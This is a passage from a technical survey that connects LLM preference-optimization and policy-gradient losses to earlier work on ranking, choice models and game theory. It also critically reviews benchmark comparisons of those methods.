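All of these arguments assume that the current policy, or one very close to it, produced the responses. Large training systems often break this assumption because they generate text and update the model at different speeds. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same update without this assumption.

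They take the paired squared loss of REBEL and contrastive policy gradient, with the current policy as the reference, apply it to every pair in a group and make one gradient step. At the start of that step all the log-ratios are zero, so only reward differences remain. Response $i$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\sum_j(r_i-r_j)=G\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the right answer beats three others and each wrong answer loses to one. The weights are therefore 3 and −1, in the same proportion as before. The derivation doesn't depend on where the responses came from, so REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline is the first gradient step of a regression loss that can use data from any source.

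A counterexample in the same paper shows that taking one gradient step per round can fail with off-policy data, despite the "secretly off-policy" label. Three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and a fixed policy samples them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, for an average reward of 0.58. Each update changes the three logits in proportion to −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. The second logit grows fastest because its action is sampled most often. The update direction never changes, so the trained policy ends up always choosing the second-best action. This resembles the coverage collapse described earlier, except that here the best action never recovers. Fully minimizing the regression loss in each round would instead favor the best action, since every action appears in the data.

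Yao and colleagues tested what REINFORCE needs to learn from old samples by training a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, using answers generated by an earlier version of the model. Plain REINFORCE collapsed, but adding PPO's clipping rule prevented this. With clipping in place, removing the probability ratio meant to correct for old data made almost no difference to performance. The clipped method also matched GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Widening the clipping range from 0.2 on both sides to 0.6 below and 2.0 above sped up learning without making it unstable, except when all the data came from the initial model.

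Ahmadian and colleagues found clipping unnecessary in a setting where the policy changed little between sampling and updating, so there was almost nothing to clip. When the samples are older, clipping limits how far the policy can follow misleading data.

Subtracting a baseline has no effect on the average gradient when the samples come from the current policy, but it can change the gradient when they come from an older one. Meta's Asymmetric REINFORCE deliberately sets the baseline below the group mean. Yao and colleagues show that, with old samples, lowering the baseline adds a term that trains the policy to imitate the earlier model's responses, which keeps the two policies close together.

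## What do preference losses owe to ranking, choice and game theory?

REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO all need a numerical reward for each response. When no program can check the answer, that number has to come from people's comparisons of responses. Statisticians developed a formula for turning comparisons into scores in the 1920s, and search engineers were training neural networks with it by 2005.

### Scores from comparisons

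Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players who had not all played each other. In 1929 he gave each player a positive strength $s_i$ and supposed that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij}=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, and it now carries their names. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways of arriving at it, including a 1988 derivation whose author seems not to have known of a similar one from 1986.

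If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, the formula becomes $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, the form used in RLHF. In the running example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. C's strength is $e^2\approx7.39$ and A's is 1, so labelers prefer C to A 88% of the time.

The odds multiply along a chain. The odds of C over B and of B over A are both $e$, so the odds of C over A are $e^2$. I. J. Good derived the model from this property in 1955.

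In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended the formula to choices among several items, where each item's probability is its strength divided by the total strength. Ziegler and colleagues used this version to model their labelers' choices among four texts. Its well-known weakness is that it handles near-duplicates badly. If people are evenly split between two responses and we add a paraphrase of one, the formula gives each of the three a probability of one third, but the people who liked the other response would probably still choose it.

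### From search engines to reward models

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, trained a neural network called RankNet to score documents so that a search engine could rank them for a query. They converted the difference between two documents' scores into a probability with the logistic function, and minimized the cross-entropy between that probability and the human judgment. When the judgment is that one document is better, this loss is the same as the reward-model loss of RLHF, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, with the query as $x$, the preferred document as $y_w$ and the other as $y_l$. If the score is a weighted sum of features, minimizing this loss is logistic regression on the differences in features, without an intercept. A reward model replaces the fixed features with a language model.

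Burges and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry's model but considered it too restrictive, because no set of strengths makes one item certain to beat another. RankNet has the same limitation, since a probability of 1 would require an infinite difference in scores. *Deep Neural Network for Learning to Rank Query-Text Pairs* (2018) describes RankNet's probability as the Bradley-Terry model and reports that Microsoft used RankNet in Bing.

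### One margin, several losses

DPO replaces the rewards with log-ratios. Let $m=\beta\,[h_\pi(y_w)-h_\pi(y_l)]$ be the *margin*, the amount by which the policy favors the preferred response, relative to the reference. DPO's loss is then the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that predicting which response wins is a classification problem, for which statisticians have many losses. Replacing the logistic loss with the squared loss $(m-1)^2$ gives identity preference optimization (IPO). The hinge loss from support vector machines, $\max(0,1-m)$, gives a version of SLiC.

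The table compares the three. A negative slope means training widens the margin. The last two columns give the margin that minimizes the loss on a single pair when 73% or 100% of labelers agree.

| Method | Loss at margin 0.5 | Slope at 0.5 | Slope at 2 | Best margin, 73% agree | Best margin, all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | 0.47 | −0.38 | −0.12 | 1.00 | Infinite |
| IPO (squared) | 0.25 | −1 | +2 | 0.46 | 1 |
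| SLiC (hinge) | 0.50 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 or more |

At a margin of 2, DPO still pushes the two responses apart, SLiC has stopped, and IPO pulls them back together. Of the three, only DPO's logistic loss recovers the Bradley-Terry rewards. SLiC's hinge loss is minimized at the same margin whether 73% or 95% of labelers agree on the better response, so a model trained with it learns which response is better but not by how much.

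Tang and colleagues prove that, for any loss in this family, the best policy is the tilted policy for the reward function that minimizes the same loss. Each method therefore has the same optimum as a two-stage procedure, but DPO, IPO and SLiC have different optima.

The infinite margin in the table motivated IPO. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if every label on a pair agrees, DPO's optimum gives the losing response zero probability, however large $\beta$ is. Unanimous labels are likely in small samples. If 80% of people prefer one response and a developer collects three labels, all three favor it 51% of the time. The problem is milder for RLHF in practice because reward models tend to underfit such extreme preferences.

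IPO's optimum is also a tilted policy, but each response's reward is its average win rate against a fixed policy. In the running example, if the fixed policy is the reference, the rewards of A, B and C become 0.39, 0.62 and 0.80 instead of 0, 1 and 2. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. If the fixed policy gives every response the same probability, the reward is a rescaled version of the score used in the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

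Near the reference policy, every smooth loss in the family behaves like a squared loss, with a strength set by the ratio of its second derivative to its first. That ratio is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss, so DPO, which uses the logistic loss, should need a larger $\beta$. In summarization experiments scored by an 11-billion-parameter preference model, Tang and colleagues found that the squared loss did best at a $\beta$ of about 1 and the logistic loss at about 10, with similar peak performance. The exponential loss also did best near 10, even though it has the same ratio as the squared loss, so the behavior of a loss at large margins must matter too.

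Ranking researchers had described this family of losses much earlier. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011) lists three losses applied to the difference between two scores: the hinge for RankSVM, the logistic for RankNet, and a squared hinge for GBRank. Tang and colleagues present the squared hinge and the exponential loss as having no counterpart yet in preference optimization. Both had already been used to rank documents, the exponential loss in RankBoost (2003). The new step was to apply them to a policy's log-ratios, as DPO had done with the logistic loss.

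### Lists and noise

Developers often have more than two responses to a prompt. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) score each response by its scaled log-ratio and examine losses from the ranking literature that apply to whole lists. One of these, ListMLE, from 2008, maximizes the probability of the observed order by applying Luce's formula repeatedly. The DPO paper had included this loss without testing it. In the running example, C comes first with probability 0.665, and B then beats A with probability 0.731, so the order C, B, A has a probability of 0.49.

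ListMLE uses only the order of the responses, so it treats quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. LiPO-λ, the method that *LiPO* recommends, instead weights each pair's logistic loss by how much swapping the two responses would change a standard measure of ranking quality. For equal gaps in quality, a swap between ranks 1 and 2 counts about twenty times as much as one between ranks 7 and 8. This weighting comes from LambdaRank, which Burges and others had developed from RankNet by 2006. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, reports that an ensemble built on LambdaRank won the main track of the Yahoo! challenge. Preference optimization went from DPO to LiPO-λ in about nine months, repeating the step that ranking researchers had taken from RankNet to LambdaRank.

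*Noise-contrastive estimation*, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, leads to the same losses by another route. It fits a model by training a classifier to tell real data from noise. The best classifier's logit is the log-ratio between the two distributions, the quantity that DPO also uses. Suppose we hide one sample from the tilted policy among several from the reference policy. The probability that response $i$ is the hidden one is

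$$\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

In 2024 Huayu Chen and colleagues trained language models to match these probabilities with a softmax of scaled log-ratios. When there are two responses and the preferred one gets all the weight, their loss becomes DPO's.

| Earlier method | Language-model method | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| RankNet | Reward-model loss | Exact equivalence |
| RankNet | DPO | Special case, with log-ratios as scores |
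| RankSVM | SLiC with a reference policy | Special case, with log-ratios as scores |
| RankSVM | Original SLiC-HF | Resemblance |
| ListMLE | Listwise DPO | Special case, with log-ratios as scores |
| ListMLE | PRO | Resemblance |
| LambdaRank | LiPO-λ | Special case, with log-ratios as scores |

Some papers claim a closer match than these grades indicate. *LiPO* calls PRO (preference ranking optimization) equivalent to the ListMLE version. But in the formula in Liu and colleagues' DPO survey, PRO divides log-probabilities by length, uses no reference policy, and adjusts the temperature for each pair of responses. The hinge version of SLiC also differs from the original *SLiC-HF* (2023), since it drops the imitation term and adds a reference policy.

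### A loss without pairs

Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimization, in 2024 for labels on single responses. They based it on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In the form given by *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), the value to maximize is

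$$\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(\beta(h_\pi(y)-z_0)\big)\quad\text{or}\quad\lambda_l\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-h_\pi(y))\big)$$

for desirable and undesirable responses respectively. The weights $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ let losses count for more than gains. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

KTO doesn't fit Tang and colleagues' scheme because it has no second response, and so no margin. It puts $z_0$ where the second response's log-ratio would be, so the partition function, which cancels in DPO, does not cancel in KTO. In Chapelle and Chang's classification, KTO would be a *pointwise* method, which scores one item at a time.

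KTO also responds much less than the logistic loss to large errors. If a desirable response falls far below the reference point, with $\beta(h_\pi-z_0)=-4$, the slope of KTO's sigmoid is only 0.018, while the logistic loss has a slope of magnitude 0.98 at a margin of −4. KTO therefore almost ignores the examples it gets most wrong, which helps if they are mislabeled and hurts if they are merely difficult.

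### Learning from comparisons before 2017

Reinforcement learning from comparisons was already a field by 2017, when Christian Wirth and colleagues published a survey of it. Histories of RLHF usually start with Christiano and colleagues' work on Atari games and simulated robots from the same year.

In 2009 Yisong Yue, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues introduced *dueling bandits*. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and receives a numerical payoff, whereas in a dueling bandit problem it picks two options and learns only which one won. The work was motivated by search engines, which can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and record which method's links get more clicks.

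Researchers soon applied comparisons to agents that act over many steps. In a 2012 method by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, an expert compares each new behavior with the best one so far. The program learns a score that agrees with the expert's answers and uses it to choose which behavior to show next. RLHF uses the same loop of collecting comparisons, fitting a score, improving the policy and asking again. Christiano and colleagues later made the loop work with deep networks on much harder tasks, while asking people about less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

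### When preferences form a cycle

All of the methods so far except KTO fit scores to comparisons, and scores always put the responses in order. People's preferences may not have one. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majorities can contradict themselves even if every voter is consistent. Suppose that labelers rank three new responses, D, E and F, as follows:

- 40% rank them D, E, F.
- 40% rank them F, D, E.
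- 20% rank them E, F, D.

Then 80% prefer D to E, 60% prefer E to F, and 60% prefer F to D. No reward function fits these majorities, because D would need a higher reward than E, E than F, and F than D. From the first two percentages, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that 86% prefer D to F, but only 40% do.

Reward-model training still produces a reward for each answer. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting rewards are 0.27 for D, 0 for F and −0.27 for E. A policy that maximizes this reward always answers D, although 60% of labelers prefer F to D.

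IPO doesn't solve this problem, because it still gives each response a single number. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) credits it with modeling non-transitive preferences, and its win rates do remain well defined in a cycle. But against an opponent that picks D, E and F equally often, D has the highest win rate (57%), so IPO with a weak penalty also settles on D.

A policy that varies its answers can do better. If it gives D and E 20% of the time each and F 60% of the time, then each of the three responses beats it exactly half the time, and so does any mixture of them. In a game where two players each submit a response and a labeler picks the winner, the rules treat both players alike, so neither can win more than half the time against best play. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 therefore implies that, for any set of preferences, there is a policy that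 no other beats more than half the time. Such a policy is a *Nash equilibrium* of the game.

The social-choice theorists Germain Kreweras (1965) and Peter Fishburn (1984) had proposed the same idea for elections, suggesting that cycles be settled by a lottery whose probabilities come from this equilibrium. In 2015, Miroslav Dudík and colleagues brought the idea to dueling bandits under the name "von Neumann winner".

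### Self-play with multiplicative weights

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire had shown in 1999 how to find such an equilibrium by repeated play. Each player uses the multiplicative update described earlier, with its current win rate as the reward. Because the preference game is symmetric, one policy can play both sides:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$$

Here $P(y\succ\pi_t)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response from the current policy. If all three responses start with equal probabilities, D's probability grows fastest. But if D reached 70%, with E and F at 15% each, F would win 56% of its comparisons and D only 53%, so F's probability would begin to catch up with D's. The policy can keep cycling like this without settling. Freund and Schapire's guarantee applies to the *average* of the policies over all rounds, which comes close to the equilibrium when the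 steps are small.

Averaging is easy for a table of three probabilities but impractical for thousands of versions of a large network. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in December 2023, adds the KL penalty of RLHF to the game. The equilibrium then satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*)/\beta}$$

This is again the tilted policy, with the win rate against the policy itself as the reward. IPO has the same formula with a fixed opponent. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, plays against a mixture of the current and reference policies and takes a mirror-descent step from that mixture. They proved that the latest policy converges, so developers don't need to average the policies across steps. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), Daniele Calandriello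 and colleagues later showed that minimizing IPO's loss on comparisons between the current policy's own responses amounts to finding an equilibrium by self-play.

Two methods from 2024 are closer to the 1999 algorithm. Self-play preference optimization (SPO), by Gokul Swamy and colleagues, samples several responses, rewards each one by the share of the others it beats, and passes these rewards to any reinforcement-learning algorithm. Yue Wu and colleagues gave the same name to a different method, abbreviated SPPO, which builds explicitly on Freund and Schapire. It fits the multiplicative update with a squared loss:

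$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\big[P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\big]\Big)^2$$

This is the Kimi-style regression loss with win rates as rewards and the mean reward as the baseline. The mean doesn't have to be estimated, because a policy's average win rate against itself is always one half.

The equilibrium and the basic update were therefore decades old. For language models, researchers had to replace a known table of win rates with a learned model that compares two responses and predicts the winner, and to work from a few samples of the enormous set of possible responses. The proof that the latest policy converges made the approach practical for large networks. Lang and colleagues then extended the approach to whole conversations with the two-anchor update described earlier.

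If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a game-theoretic formulation adds little. The response with the highest reward then beats every other at least half the time, so without a KL penalty the equilibrium and the reward-maximizing policy coincide. Lang and colleagues tested a case with an explicit reward, in which a simulated car dealer tries to get a high price. Their method used only comparisons between pairs of conversations, yet it performed as well as reinforcement learning on the reward. The advantage of game-theoretic methods thus depends on how often real preferences form cycles, which can't be determined mathematically.

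## Do the renamed methods perform differently when tuned alike?

Methods that share only an optimum, or merely resemble each other, can perform differently, and only experiments can show which performs better. In a fair experiment, every method starts from the same model, trains on the same data and is tuned with the same effort. Researchers who introduce a method usually choose their own model, data and benchmark, so their results are hard to compare. Three groups have tried to run fairer comparisons.

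### Eight preference losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight direct alignment algorithms. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning their losses depend only on the difference between the scores of two responses. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) scores a response by its log-odds under the policy, $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, instead of its log-ratio to a reference. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise, because they also push each response's score up or down separately. They prove that ASFT's preference loss is exactly binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a yes-or-no classifier.

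ORPO and ASFT originally learned from demonstrations and preferences in a single stage and had no $\beta$. To compare all eight methods on equal terms, the researchers split that stage in two and added a $\beta$. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the split raised ORPO's win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. On a summarization task, tuning $\beta$ instead of leaving it at 1 raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, far more than the gap between any two of the eight tuned methods.

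The table gives each method's best score from a search over at least six values of $\beta$ and, in most cases, several learning rates. The summarization column shows the share of 500 posts on which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a reference. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a fixed competitor's, adjusted for length. The last column shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

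| Method | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
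| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 30.8% |

On the 3-billion-parameter model, most of the differences are too small to interpret. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods score within 1.5 points of one another, with a standard error of about 0.8 on each score. The weakest of them beats the best pointwise method by 3.6 points. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model showed the same separation between pairwise and pointwise methods.

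Rankings within the pairwise group depend on how one summarizes the search. ORPO has the highest single score on the 8-billion-parameter model, but averaging the scores of each method's three best configurations puts ORPO last of the four, at 25.7%, and IPO first, at 27.1%.

### Why pairs might help

Suppose a model scores the preferred response 2 and the other 1. Raising both scores by 1 leaves DPO's loss at 0.31, because the gap has not changed. Binary cross-entropy, a pointwise loss, rises from 1.44 to 2.18, because it penalizes a positive score for the worse response. A pointwise method can therefore lower its loss by shifting all the scores for a prompt, even if the model already ranks the responses correctly.

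Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that these shifts take up capacity that a model could otherwise use for harder comparisons. They tested this with tiny networks on artificial data, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. When some prompts had higher scores overall, a gap between the two types appeared at three hidden units and closed once the network had more than four. Without those differences between prompts, all the methods were equally accurate. The explanation fits the language-model results, where the gap is small on an easy task and on a weak model, but it remains a hypothesis for those models.

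The cleanest test holds the score fixed and changes only whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. With AlphaPO's score, the pairwise loss beat the pointwise loss by 2.4 points in mathematics on the 14-billion-parameter model. With a score based on the KL divergence in the opposite direction, it led by 0.9 points.

That last score is also an exception to the conclusion that the choice of score matters less than the type of loss. Its pairwise version reached only 28.4%, 4.4 points below DPO and below all four pointwise methods in the table. Log-ratios and log-odds may be interchangeable, but a poor score can lower performance more than the wrong type of loss does.

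The study also chose each method's settings using that method's results on the same benchmark it reports, which somewhat inflates every method's score. It tried only one learning rate for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. Pairwise methods had a significant advantage on that model in a permutation test, but the test treats eight related losses as independent observations, and its four metrics all come from the same trained models. The experiments use fixed preference data, so they can't show what happens when the policy learns from its own samples.

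*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) does report large gains from modifying DPO. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its modified version has win rates of 83.6% to 87.9%, depending on the settings, against 72.1% for DPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the range is 69.5% to 77.5%, against 67.1% for DPO. These figures come from one training run per configuration, and nobody outside the project ran the baseline. But the gaps are too large to dismiss as judging noise, and Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test this method.

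### Old algorithms on a small model

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) included methods from classical reinforcement learning in its comparison. The researchers trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more than 3,500 times on summarization and on a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. Each algorithm had the same computing budget and a search over three values for each of three settings, which the researchers chose after consulting the methods' inventors. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter judge model preferred the trained model's outputs to those of the model before this training.

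| Method | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, with fresh samples | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-n distillation | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 64% | 67% |
| Direct reward optimization | 61% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| Path consistency learning | 45% | 45% |

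REINFORCE with a baseline, an algorithm from 1992, is among the best methods on both tasks. PPO scores about 10 points lower, in line with earlier results from Ahmadian's group. Spangher and colleagues also list IPO among the consistently top-performing methods, but it barely beats the starting model on the second task.

Small differences in this table mean little, because each win rate comes from only 200 prompts. For a win rate of 69%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. GRPO's 6-point lead over REINFORCE with a baseline on summaries is weak evidence that GRPO is better, and with a smaller judge, REINFORCE led 66% to 65%.

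The judge is also a problem, since Spangher and colleagues estimate its accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, a true win rate of $w$ would appear as $0.3+0.4w$. Real differences would shrink to 40% of their size, and no method could score above 70%, apart from sampling error. A measured 69% would then imply an implausible true win rate of nearly 98%. More likely, the mistakes are systematic and the judge shares some biases with the reward model used in training. In that case, the win rates partly measure how well each method fits those biases.

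For most methods, the best learning rate was the lowest one the benchmark tried, so an even lower one might have changed the ranking. Methods with similar mathematics did not always score alike. Direct reward optimization, a special case of Trust-PCL's loss, scored 16 points higher on summaries than path consistency learning, which the benchmark wrongly credits to the flow-network literature. The paper describes each method in only a sentence or two, so the gap could come from the loss, the way it treats tokens or the code.

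### Twenty versions of DPO

For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained about 240 Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. One part of the study compared DPO with 19 alternatives, running each method five times on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. None of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

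Li concludes that changing the loss function is worth about one point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. The advice may be sound, but the experiment doesn't establish that the methods are equal. ORPO averaged 53.9%, an advantage of 4.1 points, with a simple 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Its *p*-value of 0.013 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it fails Li's test because Li divides that threshold by the study's 19 comparisons, which lowers it to 0.0026.

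Some correction for testing 19 methods is necessary, because even if none of them differed from DPO, there would be a roughly one in five chance of seeing at least one *p*-value as low as ORPO's. But with only five runs per method, the stricter threshold makes real differences very hard to detect. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting effects of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations. With the correction, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations is only about 2%. An 80% chance would require a true difference of around 3.4 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points given how much DPO's scores vary.

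KTO's average is 0.7 points above DPO's, but the data are compatible with KTO being anywhere from 2.5 points worse to 4 points better. To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher would need enough runs to rule out every difference large enough to matter.

A bug makes the five runs harder to interpret. The data shuffler always used the same seed, so runs that should have differed were identical. Li found and disclosed the bug, then repeated the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters with three different seeds. In the study of 20 losses, however, 12 methods ended with the same training loss in all five runs, while their reported accuracies varied. The standard deviations behind the significance tests are hard to trust without an explanation of that variation.

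The corrected runs suggest that IPO performs better than DPO. IPO scored between 52.0% and 52.5%, and DPO between 48.2% and 49.6%. Three runs per method are too few to be conclusive, but these results give little support for an effect of only one point.

### SimPO from last to first

In Li's most striking result, SimPO came last among the preference methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. The larger models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Li tested the effect of LoRA at 3 billion parameters, found that it made little difference, and attributed the reversal to model size.

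The reversal depends on whether the evaluation looks for the model's answer only in a particular format (the strict rule) or accepts other formats too (the flexible rule).

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on demonstrations | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

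Under the flexible rule, SimPO drops to fourth of five at 7 billion parameters and DPO leads. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal. SimPO's lead under the strict rule is only two points and comes from effectively one training run per method. SimPO learned the expected format well on the larger model, but these results are weak evidence that it reasons better there.

SimPO probably scored poorly on the smaller model because of its settings. Li used fixed values for each method, with $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.5 for SimPO. At those values, the margin is met only when the preferred response's average log-probability per token exceeds the other's by 5, which makes each token about 150 times as likely, on average. Gorbatovski and colleagues cite a recommended ratio of margin to $\beta$ of 0.5, a tenth of Li's, and their best values of $\beta$ for SimPO ranged from 0.5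 to 20. With tuning, SimPO performed about as well as the other pairwise methods.

Li's study did not tune DPO either. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best $\beta$ ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 depending on the model and data. The same $\beta$ also has different effects in different losses, so setting $\beta=0.1$ for every method doesn't treat them alike.

### Loss functions at larger scale

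Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. Instead of comparing scores at one moment, they fit a curve to each run:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the success rate on held-out problems after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting rate. $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which it has made half its total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the success rate rises. Two methods can thus differ in how fast they learn, in their ceilings, or in both. Three repeated runs gave a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

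Khatri and colleagues compared three ways of scaling the advantages: dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's group, as in GRPO, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing at all, as in Dr. GRPO. All three performed similarly. GRPO weights easy and hard prompts differently from REINFORCE, but with 16 answers per prompt the difference had little effect on the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports something similar about the choice of baseline, describing RLOO as "slightly cleaner, not different in kind" compared with GRPO.

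The choice of loss initially seemed to matter much more. DAPO's loss had a clearly lower performance ceiling than two newer ones, GSPO and CISPO. GSPO computes the ratio between new and old probabilities for the whole response instead of each token. CISPO weights each token's REINFORCE gradient by that token's ratio, up to a maximum, so unlike PPO's clipping it never drops a token entirely. Khatri and colleagues describe CISPO, which did best of the three, as a combination of two older methods, the ordinary policy gradient and truncated importance sampling, the second of which they trace to a 2008 statistics paper.

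Much of CISPO's advantage disappeared in a later test. The researchers combined the best choices into one recipe, then reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. With DAPO's loss in place of CISPO's, the recipe reached a similar ceiling but climbed less steeply, with $B=1.77$ instead of 2.01. If both runs had made half their total gains at the same compute, then at four times that compute they would have made 92% of them with DAPO's loss and 94% with CISPO's. CISPO was also less sensitive to its clipping setting, which makes it easier to tune.

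Numerical precision may explain part of the change. Large systems use different software to generate text and to train on it, and the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Computing the model's last layer more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early experiment. Khatri and colleagues report that this correction particularly helps losses like those of GRPO and DAPO. The final recipe already included the correction, so DAPO's early deficit may have been largely a numerical problem.

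The combined recipe still had a higher performance ceiling than versions of the recipes used by DeepSeek, Qwen, Magistral and MiniMax. These recipes differ in many ways at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

In Li's experiments, models trained with CISPO answered only 0.15% of problems correctly at 0.5 billion parameters and 5.2% at 1.5 billion. Li calls this a pathological failure and reports that the KL divergence became undefined. Khatri and colleagues' results could suggest that CISPO is the best loss, but they tested a version that clips differently from Li's.

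### Speed and stability

Methods that reach similar rewards at different speeds can look very different if training stops early. *TIER* (2026) compares three algorithms on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that learns to use several tools in sequence. DAPO reached a training reward of about 0.9 by step 100. GRPO stayed between 0.72 and 0.75 from step 100 to step 350, then rose sharply and approached 0.9 by step 500. A researcher who stopped at step 300 would have found DAPO far better, even though most of the gap had closed by step 500.

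Closely related methods can also differ in stability. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compares three policy-gradient methods, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that learned to answer questions with a search engine. The prompt and reward were the same throughout. REINFORCE without a baseline was the most accurate overall. GRPO often collapsed during training, while REINFORCE and PPO were stable.

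### Fresh samples and fixed data

The clearest performance differences may come from the data rather than the loss. In Li's corrected runs at 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 52.2% for IPO, the best offline preference method, and 49.1% for DPO. GRPO sampled new answers during training and a checker graded each one, so the gap can't be attributed to sampling alone. GRPO also used about eight times as many GPU-hours as DPO.

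The advantage did not appear in every test. At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 32.5% and IPO 34.5%, perhaps because the smaller model produced too few correct answers to learn from. On MATH, a harder set of problems not used in training, the five methods that Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another.

When Spangher and colleagues ran DPO on new preference data collected during training, it performed about as well as REINFORCE with a baseline. This fits the idea that sampling matters more than whether the loss comes from preference learning or reinforcement learning. But their benchmark has no offline DPO run, so it doesn't measure how much the new data helped.

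### Weak baselines and noisy tests

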